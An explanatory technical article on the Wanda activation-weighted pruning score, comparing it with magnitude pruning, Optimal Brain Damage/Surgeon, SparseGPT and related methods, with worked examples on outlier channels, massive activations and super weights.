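# Activation-weighted importance scores for choosing which weights to edit, and their links to magnitude-based pruning

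## What is a weight importance score, and why is a weight's size not enough?

A weight importance score is a number that estimates how much a neural network's output depends on a given parameter. Large language models have billions of parameters, and almost all of them are weights, which are entries in big matrices. Engineers who want a smaller model need to know which weights they can delete. The simplest rule uses only size and deletes the weights closest to zero. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a different method, called Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the strength of its input on some sample text. Other researchers have since used the same score to find the weights that matter for one particular behaviour, so that they can change the behaviour by changing those weights.

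The case for bringing the input into it starts with what a weight does.

### Linear layers and activations

A linear layer takes in a vector $x$ and puts out a vector $y = Wx$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights (some layers also add a constant vector). For a single output the sum is

$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j .$$

Row $i$ of the weight matrix holds the weights that feed output $i$, and column $j$ holds the weights that multiply input channel $j$. Setting the weight $W_{ij}$ to zero therefore removes one term, $W_{ij}x_j$, from output $i$ and leaves the other outputs unchanged. The size of that term depends on both the weight and the input $x_j$.

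The other number, $x_j$, is an activation, which is a value the model computes as it processes text. Unlike weights, which are fixed once training ends, activations vary between texts and between tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same text.

A transformer, the design behind most language models, is a stack of blocks with two parts each. The attention part carries information between tokens. It has linear layers that turn each token's vector into "queries", "keys" and "values", and one more that produces the output. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network), works on one token at a time. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, write the MLP of a Llama-style model as

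$$y = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot(W_{\text{up}}h)\big).$$

Here $h$ is the token's vector, SiLU is a smooth function that brings large negative numbers close to zero, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate and up matrices widen the vector, and the down matrix narrows it back to its original size. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, $h$ has 2,048 entries and the wide vector has 8,192, so each of the three matrices holds about 16.8 million weights.

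Before a vector enters either part of the block, the model normalises it, rescaling it to a standard overall size. The block then adds the part's output to the original vector through a residual connection. A large value that one layer adds can therefore persist through many later layers.

In the models that Sun and colleagues pruned, linear layers inside the blocks hold around 99% of all parameters, so the question of which weights matter in a language model is mostly about the weight matrices of these layers.

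### One ranking, two uses

Pruning deletes weights to reduce the storage and compute a model needs, while preserving its performance as much as possible. Weight editing deletes or rescales chosen weights to change what the model does. Both require ranking weights by how much they affect what the model does on given text. Pruning then removes the lowest-ranked weights, while editing changes the highest-ranked ones.

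A weight's importance also depends on the text the model processes. Suppose channel $j$ is zero on every token of some collection of documents. The layer's output on those documents would be the same whether $W_{ij}$ was 0.001 or 1,000. On other documents the channel may be nonzero, and the same weight may matter a great deal.

### Magnitude pruning and its assumption

Magnitude pruning needs no text. A program sorts the weights by absolute value, either within each layer or across the whole network, and zeroes the ones below a threshold. Sun and colleagues credit the standard form to Han and colleagues (2015). LeCun and colleagues had already published a pruning method in 1989 that used second derivatives of the training objective to estimate the effect of deleting each weight. Magnitude pruning is cruder, but it did well on smaller networks. Researchers used it to find extremely sparse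 networks, and it became the baseline for later methods, though most pruning work of that period also involved retraining. It has worked less well on large language models, even at fairly low sparsity.

A layer with two inputs and one output is enough to show what can go wrong. Sun and colleagues use this case to motivate their score:

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2, \qquad |w_1| \le |w_2| .$$

We must remove one of the two weights while changing $y$ as little as possible. Magnitude pruning always removes $w_1$, the smaller one. This is the right choice if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are similar in size, because the smaller weight then contributes less to $y$. Magnitude pruning relies on this condition, but we can't check it from the weights alone.

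Some made-up numbers: let $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 0.5$, with inputs $x_1 = 40$ and $x_2 = 0.5$. The two terms are 4 and 0.25, so $y = 4.25$. Magnitude pruning deletes $w_1$ and leaves $y = 0.25$, which wrecks the output. Deleting the weight that is five times larger would have left $y = 4$. In general the smaller weight contributes more whenever

$$\frac{|x_1|}{|x_2|} > \frac{|w_2|}{|w_1|},$$

and here the inputs differ by a factor of 80 while the weights differ by a factor of 5. The obvious repair is to rank weights by the product of the two sizes, and Wanda's score does this with a measure of each channel's typical strength over many tokens.

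Size is still a fair way to compare weights within a single column, since they all multiply the same input channel. It becomes less reliable for comparing weights across columns as the channels' activations differ more in size.

### How unequal the inputs are

An input of 40 next to an input of 0.5 is realistic. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers et al., 2022), a paper about storing models in 8-bit numbers, examined the hidden states (the vectors a model carries for each token) of transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. It counted a channel as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% or more of the token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, six channels met these criteria, and the most common of them had a median value of −40. These values appeared in the inputs to the attention layers and to the first layers of the MLP, so they multiply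 weights.

People often say that such channels are about 100 times larger than the rest. This figure comes from the Wanda paper's description of the 2022 result, and it compares the outliers with typical hidden-state values. Dettmers and colleagues themselves give a factor of 3 to 20, but they compare the outliers with the largest values in the other channels, which usually stay between −3.5 and 3.5. Both figures can be right, since a value of 40 is about 11 times 3.5 and 100 times 0.4. The comparison with typical values is probably more relevant for ranking weights, because most weights multiply typical values most of the time.

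The channels are also important to the model. When Dettmers and colleagues set them to zero (at most seven in any model), perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 600 to 1,000%. Zeroing seven random channels raised it by about 0.1%. A small weight can therefore be important if it takes its input from one of these channels.

The problem seems to get worse with scale. The smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, had a single outlier channel, which affected a quarter of the layers and 6% of token positions. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, outliers appeared in every layer and at about 75% of positions. The jump between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters looks sudden, though Dettmers and colleagues found a smooth rise when they plotted the same data against perplexity instead of parameter count. This fits the record of magnitude pruning, which worked on small networks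 but became less effective as networks grew, though the match in timing does not establish that outliers were the cause.

Outlier channels are easy to confuse with a second kind of extreme value, called massive activations. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, a later paper with the same first author as Wanda, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for single huge values instead of persistently large channels. In LLaMA2-7B they found a value of 2,622 in a hidden state whose median magnitude was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values in that hidden state were massive activations, and they appeared in two fixed channels, only on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. When Sun and colleagues applied the 2022 test for outlier channels to the same model, it identified ten channels, none of which matched the two with massive activations.

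Setting the four massive activations to zero made the model's perplexity infinite and cut its average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values instead changed almost nothing. So they behave like constants that the model depends on, whatever the text.

Newer models still have massive activations. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced them in Qwen3-4B and other models to the MLP of one particular layer. Residual connections then carry them forward. Mao and colleagues found them in six models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

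Normalisation scales down values in the thousands before they reach the linear layers, but the resulting values are still uneven. Mao and colleagues fed five random tokens to Llama-3.2-1B and looked at the vectors entering the MLP where the massive activations begin. For the first token, channel 894 had a value of 8.8 and every other channel was below 2 in absolute value. For the other four tokens, channel 894 ranged from about −0.8 to 1.0.

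They then replaced the real input with random numbers and moved the largest one into channel 894. The MLP's output showed massive activations. Moving the same number into channel 0 or channel 1742 did not produce them. The weights in column 894 of the gate and up matrices evidently affect some tokens in a way that their sizes alone would not suggest, and this effect is nearly absent on other tokens.

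### Super weights

In the most extreme known case of uneven importance, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that deleting a single weight can ruin a model with billions of them. They called such a weight a super weight. Most of the models they examined had no more than three, and the most in any model was six. All the super weights were in the down matrix of an MLP, usually in an early layer.

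In Llama-7B there is one, in row 3968 and column 7003 of a down matrix near the start of the model. Yu and colleagues compared deleting it with deleting the 7,000 other largest weights while leaving it in place:

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy, seven tests | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Super weight deleted | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other largest weights deleted | 69.22% | 6.08 |

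The paper's introduction describes accuracy as effectively falling to zero after the deletion, which overstates the results in its table. Accuracy came close to zero on only one test, where the model has to predict the last word of a passage. On the multiple-choice tests, accuracy dropped to roughly the level of guessing.

Yu and colleagues state that some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight. Apple, where most of the team worked, repeats in its summary of the research that the super weight is not the largest. Yu and colleagues describe it as an outlier in size that multiplies an input that is also an outlier, producing a product that dominates one output. In the two-input example, by contrast, a small weight has the larger effect because of its input. In both cases, the product explains the effect, while the weight's rank by size does not.

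To find super weights, Yu and colleagues ran a single prompt through the model and plotted the largest input and the largest output of every down matrix. If both spike in the same layer, the channel of the input spike gives the super weight's column and the channel of the output spike gives its row. They then deleted that weight and repeated the search until the spikes had mostly disappeared.

The output spike is a massive activation of the kind described above, and deleting the super weight of Llama-7B shrank it by 75%. The smaller activation explains only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues deleted the weight but restored the activation by hand, average accuracy recovered to about 50%, which regained about 42% of the accuracy lost. The deletion also shifted the model's predictions towards filler words. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability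 of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

In a small weight-editing experiment in the same paper, Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors between 0 and 3 and found that some amplification improved average accuracy. They acknowledge that the gains were tiny. On one science test, for example, Llama-7B's accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.4%.

A replication gives more direct evidence that size is not enough. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the published super weights in five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to nearly 48,000. For five other models, they had no published positions, so they zeroed the two largest weights in the down matrices instead, with no effect. The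 perplexity of Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at 12.21, even though its largest weights (about 1.20) were bigger than those of OLMo-1B (0.83).

Subramanian and colleagues' experiment shows that picking the largest weights is not a reliable way to find super weights. In their abstract, they also conclude that the damage from deleting super weights does not extend to all language models. The experiment does not establish this, because they searched the second group of models by weight size alone, and those models may well have super weights that a search for activation spikes would find.

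Super weights also seem to matter for almost any text. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 random passages through OLMo-1B and found that the same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes on every passage. Anyone pruning a model should keep such weights. They are also a risk when editing, because a weight the model needs for all text will look important for whichever behaviour the editor is targeting.

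## How is the activation-weighted score computed, and what does it leave out?

For the weight $W_{ij}$, which links input channel $j$ to output $i$, Wanda's score is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert .$$

Here $X_j$ is the list of values that channel $j$ takes over every token of the calibration data, which is some sample text. The activation norm $\lVert X_j\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of those values. Each channel has one norm, which all the weights in its column share.

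### Computing the scores

Computing the scores takes one run of the text through the model and needs no labels or gradients. At each linear layer, the norm of an input channel is the square root of the sum of its squared values over the whole text. Each weight's score is its absolute value multiplied by the norm of its input channel.

Sun and colleagues used 128 sequences from C4, a large collection of web text. *Don't Be Greedy, Just Relax! Pruning LLMs via Frank-Wolfe* (Roux, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a LLaMA-2-7B layer with 4,096 input channels. If each of the 128 sequences has 4,096 tokens, the layer receives over two billion activations, but the score uses only 4,096 numbers computed from them, one per input channel.

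For pruning, the program deletes weights one layer at a time, from first to last. It therefore computes each layer's norms from a model whose earlier layers it has already pruned.

A toy layer with three input channels and two outputs shows the arithmetic. Suppose the calibration data has four tokens (the rows of $X$):

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0.5 & 1\\ 5 & -0.5 & 2\\ 5 & 0.5 & -2\\ 5 & 0.5 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -2.0 & 1.0\\ 0.1 & 0.3 & -0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

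The first channel has norm $\sqrt{25+25+25+25} = 10$, and the other two have norms 1 and 3. Multiplying the columns gives

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 & 3\\ 1 & 0.3 & 1.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Wanda compares the weights within each row and removes those with the lowest scores. In row 1, it removes −2.0 first because its input is so weak, even though it is the largest weight in magnitude in the matrix. Magnitude pruning would first remove 0.5, which has the highest Wanda score in the matrix. In row 2, Wanda removes 0.3 first and magnitude pruning removes 0.1. Ranking all six weights together by Wanda score would remove every weight in row 2 before any in row 1, so the result depends on the comparison group as well as the formula.

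### What the score measures

Sun and colleagues motivated the score with the two-input example, but it also has an exact meaning. Suppose we set $W_{ij}$ to zero and leave every other weight alone. At token $t$, output $i$ changes by $-W_{ij}X_{tj}$. Over all tokens the size of the change is

$$\sqrt{\sum_t (W_{ij}X_{tj})^2} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert = S_{ij}.$$

In the toy layer, deleting the weight −2.0 changes the first output by 1, −1, 1 and 1 on the four tokens. The norm of these changes is 2, which is the weight's score.

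This derivation is exact. Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *QK-Wanda*, and Roux and colleagues both point out that the weight with the lowest score is the single weight whose removal changes the layer's output least. The score is also exact for rescaling, since multiplying a weight by $1+\alpha$ changes the output by $|\alpha|S_{ij}$. Deletion is the case $\alpha=-1$.

If every channel has the same norm, the score is a constant times $|W_{ij}|$, so the ranking is the same as in magnitude pruning.

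Sun and colleagues also tried replacing the L2 norm in the score with the sum of the absolute values (L1) or the largest absolute value (L∞). They found that L2 tended to work better, "possibly" because it is smoother. The derivation shows that each norm is exact for a different measure of damage. If damage is the sum of the absolute changes over tokens, the damage from deleting a weight is $|W_{ij}|$ times the L1 norm. If damage is the largest absolute change on any token, it is $|W_{ij}|$ times the L∞ norm. The L2 norm corresponds to squared error, which SparseGPT and similar methods are also designed to keep small. The derivation doesn't explain why squared error should be the best guide to a model's perplexity.

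The choice matters most for channels that are rarely active. Take 100 tokens, one channel that is always 1, and another that is 20 on a single token and 0 elsewhere:

| Channel | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 20 once, otherwise 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The steady channel is five times as strong as the second channel under the L1 norm, half as strong under L2, and a twentieth as strong under L∞. Massive activations, which appear on only a few tokens, resemble the second channel.

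#### One norm for all the text, or one per prompt

Wanda pools all tokens into a single norm per channel. Weight editing often involves comparing norms from two sets of prompts, and then it matters how the prompts are combined. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, who edit weights so that models lie less when ordered to, compute a separate norm for each prompt and average these. If $a_p$ is a channel's norm on prompt $p$ and there are $N$ prompts, the two statistics are

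$$\text{pooled} = \sqrt{\sum_p a_p^2} = \sqrt{N}\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_p a_p^2}, \qquad \text{per-prompt} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p a_p .$$

For similar prompts, the pooled norm grows as $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of prompts. A set with four times as many prompts therefore has twice the pooled norm, which distorts comparisons between sets of different sizes. Within a single set, $\sqrt{N}$ is the same for every channel, so it cannot change the ranking.

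The average per-prompt norm and the pooled norm can still rank channels differently, because pooling squares the norms and so gives more weight to channels that are strong on a few prompts. With two prompts, a channel with norms 5 and 5 has an average of 5 and a pooled norm of about 7.1. A channel with norms 0 and 8 has a lower average (4) but a higher pooled norm (8).

Averaging per prompt doesn't remove the effect of prompt length, since a longer prompt has more squared activations to add. In Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' data, the prompts that asked for falsehoods were longer than the matched truthful ones, at most about 19 tokens versus 12. They calculate that length alone could raise the ratio of the norms by a factor of at most 1.26, well below the 2.7 their method required to count a channel as more active.

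They also ran their edit with both per-prompt and pooled norms. The four edited models answered honestly 91.0% of the time on average with per-prompt norms and 92.5% with pooled norms. Per-prompt norms did 3.5 points better on Llama-3.1-8B but 6.8 points worse on Phi-4-mini.

### Relation to second-order pruning

The squared score $W_{ij}^2\lVert X_j\rVert^2$ has a much older relative. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, wanted to get beyond the assumption that a weight's size equals its importance, and they validated their alternative on a network that read handwritten digits. They estimated how much the training error $E$ would rise if they deleted weight $w_k$. A Taylor expansion gives the change in error as

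$$\delta E \approx \sum_k g_k\,\delta w_k + \tfrac12\sum_{k,l} H_{kl}\,\delta w_k\,\delta w_l ,$$

where $g$ holds the first derivatives and $H$, the Hessian matrix, holds the second derivatives. Training has brought the network close to a minimum, so the first derivatives are about zero. Optimal Brain Damage also drops every entry of $H$ off the diagonal, which leaves a cost of $\tfrac12 H_{kk}w_k^2$ for deleting $w_k$.

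We can apply the same method to one row of a linear layer, replacing the training error with the squared change in that row's output. The second derivative with respect to $W_{ij}$ is then $2\lVert X_j\rVert^2$, and the estimated increase in error from deleting the weight is $W_{ij}^2\lVert X_j\rVert^2$, which is Wanda's score squared. Two of the approximations are now exact, because the error is quadratic and is at its minimum of zero before any deletion. Ignoring the off-diagonal entries also makes no difference if we delete only one weight. Sun and colleagues accordingly call Wanda a renaissance of Optimal Brain Damage. The important difference is that Wanda measures damage to the output of one layer, while Optimal Brain Damage estimated damage to the training objective of the whole network.

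Hassibi and Stork objected to the diagonal assumption. In *Second Order Derivatives for Network Pruning* (1993) they proposed Optimal Brain Surgeon, which keeps the full Hessian and adjusts the surviving weights after each deletion. The cost of deleting $w_q$ becomes

$$\frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}} .$$

Of the three methods tested on a small network trained to compute exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), only Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted the correct weights every time.

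SparseGPT, which Frantar and Alistarh published in 2023, brought this idea to large language models, again with a single layer's output as the target. Its score is

$$\frac{W_{ij}^2}{\big[(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}\big]_{jj}} .$$

The diagonal entries of $X^{\top}X$ are the squared activation norms. The off-diagonal entry $(j,k)$ is $X_j\cdot X_k$, the product of channels $j$ and $k$ summed over tokens, so it is large when the two channels rise and fall together. The small number $\lambda$ ensures that the inverse exists.

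Sun and colleagues show how to get from here to Wanda. Set $\lambda=0$ and keep only the diagonal of $X^{\top}X$. To invert a diagonal matrix we take the reciprocal of each entry, so

$$\frac{W_{ij}^2}{1/\lVert X_j\rVert^2} = \big(|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert\big)^2 .$$

SparseGPT inverts the full matrix and then takes the diagonal of the inverse, whereas the reduction to Wanda drops the off-diagonal entries before inverting.

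Replacing the diagonal of the inputs' second-moment matrix with the identity matrix simplifies the score further, to that of magnitude pruning, as *HASSLE-free* (2025) notes. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes a hierarchy in which magnitude pruning uses no information about the inputs, Wanda uses the diagonal of this matrix, and SparseGPT uses all of it. In *Thanos* (2025), Ilin and Richtárik write that Wanda is to SparseGPT as Optimal Brain Damage is to Optimal Brain Surgeon.

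All three scores multiply a weight's size by a number that depends only on its column, so they rank the weights within a column in the same order. When Sun and colleagues compared weights only within columns on LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, all three scores gave a perplexity of 8.86.

#### What the full inverse adds

The quantity $1/[(X^{\top}X)^{-1}]_{jj}$ is the squared norm of what remains of channel $j$ after subtracting its best approximation by a weighted sum of the other channels. SparseGPT's score (with $\lambda=0$) is thus the squared output error that remains after removing a weight, once the other weights in the row have been optimally adjusted to compensate. It can never exceed Wanda's squared score.

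If two channels each have norm 1 and $X_1\cdot X_2 = 0.9$, Wanda's squared score for the first weight is $w_1^2$, while SparseGPT's is $(1-0.9^2)\,w_1^2 = 0.19\,w_1^2$. SparseGPT's score is lower because it accounts for adding $0.9\,w_1$ to the second weight, which makes up for most of the error from removing the first.

A low SparseGPT score means that adjusting the other weights in the row can compensate for deleting a weight. Deleting that weight without adjusting the others may still change the output a lot. For a single deletion without adjustment, Wanda's score correctly measures the change in output.

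The number of steps needed to compute the inverse also grows with the cube of the layer's width, while the number needed for Wanda's score grows with the square. On LLaMA-7B, Sun and colleagues took 203 seconds to compute SparseGPT's scores and 0.54 seconds to compute Wanda's, not counting the run through the text that both methods require.

### When the standard deviation is the better statistic

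A bias, the constant that some linear layers add to each output, can also make up for a deleted weight. Coello de Portugal Mecke, Alyoussef and colleagues, in *STADE*, built a pruning score on this. Let channel $j$ have mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ over tokens. The term that a deletion removes has two parts:

$$W_{ij}x_j = W_{ij}\mu_j + W_{ij}(x_j-\mu_j).$$

The first part is a constant, so adding $W_{ij}\mu_j$ to the bias restores it. The remaining average squared error is $\sigma_j^2W_{ij}^2$. If the bias can change, the best single weight to delete is therefore the one with the smallest $|W_{ij}|\sigma_j$.

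This can reverse Wanda's ranking. In the toy layer, the first channel is 5 on every token, so its standard deviation is zero. We can delete the weight 0.5 and add 2.5 to the first output's bias without changing the outputs. STADE's score for that weight is 0, while Wanda's is 5, the highest in the matrix.

If a layer's bias stays fixed or doesn't exist, Wanda makes the best single deletion whatever the means of the layer's inputs are. The error from deleting $W_{ij}$ is then $(\sigma_j^2+\mu_j^2)W_{ij}^2$, where $\sigma_j^2+\mu_j^2$ is the channel's average squared activation, or $\lVert X_j\rVert^2$ divided by the number of tokens. *STADE* (Coello de Portugal Mecke et al., 2025) is therefore too strict about these layers when it concludes that Wanda is optimal only if the inputs have mean zero. An earlier version of the paper also required the layer to have no bias.

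Their appendix derives this second formula and tests it as a separate method, STADE*. In all fifteen comparisons on Qwen3 models, its perplexity was within 2% of Wanda's, as expected from two versions of the same score.

They also argue that the choice of statistic should depend on the normalisation step before each layer, because LayerNorm centres the inputs by subtracting a mean, while RMSNorm, which Llama and Qwen models use, does not. But the derivation requires each channel to average zero over tokens, and LayerNorm subtracts the average over the channels of one token. A channel that is high on every token can therefore stay high after LayerNorm.

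Their experiment on OPT-125m, a small model with LayerNorm, matched their prediction. Wanda did better than STADE when they pruned only the first layer of each MLP, which follows the normalisation, and worse when they pruned only the second. A combined method that picks the statistic by layer made little difference at 50% sparsity. Its perplexity was within 0.3 of Wanda's on all seven OPT models.

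Results on models without biases are harder to explain. Llama and Qwen models have none in these layers, so STADE adds them. Leaving the new biases out should hand the advantage back to Wanda, and often it doesn't. Here is perplexity on four Qwen3 models after removing two of every four consecutive weights:

| Model | Wanda | STADE, no bias added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 190.03 | 13,785.28 |
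| Qwen3-1.7B | 61.63 | 46.90 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.17 | 131.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.41 | 15.20 |

Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues could not find the cause of the two spikes. For the cases where STADE wins, they observe that the best rule for one layer need not be the best for the model. Another possible reason is that the constant parts of many deletions cancel. The biases that STADE added were tiny, with absolute values summing to less than 0.01 in every layer, so including the mean in each weight's score may overstate the damage. This explanation is a guess, but a score computed for each weight separately cannot capture such cancellation.

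### Deleting several weights at once

Real pruning removes about half the weights in a row, and the exactness of the score does not carry over. If $D$ is the set of deleted weights in row $i$, the squared change in output $i$ is

$$\Big\lVert\sum_{j\in D}W_{ij}X_j\Big\rVert^2 = \sum_{j\in D}S_{ij}^2 \;+\; 2\sum_{\substack{j<k\\ j,k\in D}}W_{ij}W_{ik}\,(X_j\cdot X_k).$$

The first sum adds up the squared scores. The second contains the cross terms, one for each pair of deleted weights. A cross term is zero if the two channels are uncorrelated in the sense that $X_j\cdot X_k=0$. Otherwise its sign depends on the signs of the two weights and of $X_j\cdot X_k$. Weights in different rows feed different outputs, so they have no cross terms within the layer.

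An extreme case is two identical channels, each with norm 10, whose weights in some row are 1 and −1. Both weights score 10, and deleting either one changes the output by 10. Deleting both changes nothing because their contributions cancel, but Wanda would still favor keeping them. If both weights were 1, deleting both would change the output by 20. The squared error would be 400, twice the 200 given by adding the squared scores.

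SparseGPT handles this case well. It scores both weights near zero because their channels are perfect substitutes for each other. When it deletes the weight 1, it adds almost exactly 1 to the other weight, changing it from −1 to approximately 0.

Less extreme cross terms can also matter. In the first row of the toy layer, Wanda would first delete −2.0 and 1.0, which have scores 2 and 3. Adding the squared scores predicts a squared error of 13, but the two channels have $X_2\cdot X_3=-1.5$, so the cross term is $+6$ and the true error is 19. If −2.0 and 0.5 were deleted instead, the predicted error would be $4+25=29$, but the cross term is $-10$, so the true error would also be 19.

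Roux and colleagues describe Wanda as a greedy method, meaning that it takes the best single step each time. They add that computing all the scores at the start is the same as recomputing them after every deletion, since deleting one weight changes neither the other weights nor their inputs. This holds if each step counts only the new error relative to the already pruned layer. If error is measured against the original layer, the error added by the next deletion includes its cross terms with all the earlier deletions, which Wanda leaves out.

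Finding the exact best set of weights is impractical because the number of possible masks grows exponentially with the number of weights. SparseFW, a method from Roux and colleagues, instead lets each mask entry take any value between 0 and 1, minimises the full error, including its cross terms, and then rounds the result. It reduced the error in a layer's output by up to 80% compared with Wanda.

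The pruned models did not improve to match. When SparseFW was free to choose among all the weights, perplexity was consistently worse than with the simpler methods. It improved once Roux and colleagues protected some of the weights with high Wanda scores from pruning, and it was best when they protected 90% of the highest-scoring weights and optimised over the rest. So Wanda's score seems to identify weights that matter to the model even where a better solution to the layer's own problem would delete them. The cross terms are a real omission, but accounting for them fully within each layer can make the model worse.

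By the triangle inequality, deleting any set of weights changes an output by at most the sum of the scores of the deleted weights in its row. Rescaling those weights by $1+\alpha$ instead changes the output by at most $|\alpha|$ times that sum. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues use a bound of this kind to motivate their editing rule. The bound can be very loose. For the two identical channels with weights 1 and −1, it is 20, but the actual change is zero.

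### Signs, and the rest of the model

The score depends on $|W_{ij}|$, which drops the weight's sign, so two weights with equal scores may push the same output in opposite directions. This matters little in pruning, but an editor wants a particular change, and a high score indicates only that deleting the weight will have a large effect on the layer.

The score also treats every output of the layer as equally important, although later steps may amplify some outputs and discard others. In the MLP formula given earlier, the model multiplies each entry of the up matrix's output by the matching entry of a gate. Where the gate is near zero, changing the up matrix's output has almost no effect on what follows, even if the deleted weight had a high score.

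Ilin and Richtárik worked out the same point for attention, where the model compares tokens by multiplying queries with keys. Deleting a query weight changes these products only in so far as the matching coordinate of the keys is active. In the simplest case, with one set of keys for each set of queries, the exact squared cost is

$$W_{ij}^2\,\lVert X_j\rVert^2\,\lVert K_i\rVert^2 ,$$

where $K_i$ lists the values of key coordinate $i$ over all tokens. For key weights the last factor comes from the queries. The new factor is the same for a whole row, so it normally leaves the order within a row unchanged. It can reorder weights from different rows, and it puts query and key weights on a common scale.

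Wanda scores from different matrices have no common scale. In a model without biases, multiplying all the query weights by 10 and dividing all the key weights by 10 leaves every product of a query and a key unchanged, so the model behaves identically. But each query weight's Wanda score becomes ten times as high, and each key weight's becomes a tenth as high. A ranking that mixes weights from different matrices therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

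Ilin and Richtárik tested the extended score, which they call QK-Wanda, by pruning only the query and key weights of 15 models. At 50% sparsity, it cut the error in the query-key products by an average of 60% compared with Wanda. On Llama 2 70B at 80% sparsity, it also gave 20.3% lower perplexity than Wanda on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. On Llama-3.1-70B, however, perplexity was substantially higher than with Wanda, even though the error in the products was lower.

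Yi and Richtárik, in *Symmetric Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025), add a second penalty on the output side of the weight matrix. The score then combines each weight's size with one norm for its input and another for its output. Wanda is the special case with the output term set to zero. Gradient-based scores estimate the effect on a loss computed at the end of the model, which requires a backward pass.

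Edits to several layers also interact. The derivation of Wanda's score holds the layer's input fixed, but once an earlier layer has changed, the input to the later ones changes too. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues write the total change in a layer's output, with tokens as rows, as

$$X(W'-W)^{\top} + \Delta X\,W'^{\top},$$

where $W'$ is the edited matrix and $\Delta X$ is the change in its input. The scores limit only the first term. When Wanda measures each layer's norms on the already pruned model, it keeps the norms up to date, but the errors from earlier layers still pass through as $\Delta X$.

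## How well does the score pick weights that can be removed?

To prune a model with the score, a program goes through the linear layers in order. In each layer, it sets the lowest-scoring weights in each row to zero, then measures the next layer's inputs on the model as pruned so far. It does not change the remaining weights. Sun and colleagues remove the same share of weights from every linear layer, but they do not prune the first layer, which turns tokens into vectors, or the last, which turns vectors into predictions.

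### Where the zeros may fall

In unstructured pruning, the zeros can fall anywhere in a row. Two stricter patterns also remove half the weights. The 2:4 pattern requires two zeros in every four consecutive weights of a row, and the 4:8 pattern requires four in every eight.

Suppose a row has eight weights with scores 9, 8, 7, 6, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Unstructured pruning at 50% deletes the last four, and so does 4:8 pruning. 2:4 pruning must delete two weights from each half of the row, so it deletes the weights scoring 7 and 6 and keeps those scoring 3 and 4. The squared scores of the deleted weights then add up to 90 instead of 30.

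The reason to accept this loss is speed, since some NVIDIA chips can skip the zeros in a 2:4 pattern. Sun and colleagues measured matrix multiplications about 1.6 times as fast in LLaMA-65B, and the whole of LLaMA-7B ran 1.24 times as fast. Scattered zeros often bring little speedup without special hardware or software, so Kinas, Ociepa and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik-Minitron-7B*, did not use Wanda to compress a Polish language model from 11 to 7.35 billion parameters. Instead, they removed whole components and then trained the smaller model to imitate the original.

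### Which weights compete with each other

The 2:4 pattern is one example of a comparison group, since each weight competes only with its three neighbours. Wanda's default group is the row. Sun and colleagues tested several groupings on LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, without adjusting the surviving weights. The unpruned model's perplexity on WikiText was 5.68, and the pruned models had these perplexities:

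| Score | Whole matrix | Within rows | Within columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 17.29 | 13.41 | 8.86 |
| SparseGPT | 7.91 | 7.41 | 8.86 |
| Wanda | 7.95 | 7.26 | 8.86 |

Within a column, only magnitude separates the weights, so the three scores rank them the same way. Magnitude pruning works best by far when it compares weights within columns. This grouping closes about 84% of the gap between magnitude pruning's usual result (17.29) and Wanda's (7.26) without using any activations. Most of the damage from magnitude pruning in this model therefore seems to come from comparing weights across columns. But grouping by column also removes half the weights from the strongest input channels, and Wanda does better when it can keep more of those weights.

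Ranking weights within each row gives better perplexity than ranking them across the whole matrix, but the reason is harder to explain. For a given number of deletions, whole-matrix ranking minimizes the sum of the deleted weights' squared scores, so it should damage the layer's output less, ignoring cross terms between those weights. Sun and colleagues conclude that language models need deletions to be balanced across outputs. Whole-matrix ranking can remove all of an output's weights if their scores are low, as in the toy layer earlier, and later layers may need that output even though its values are small.

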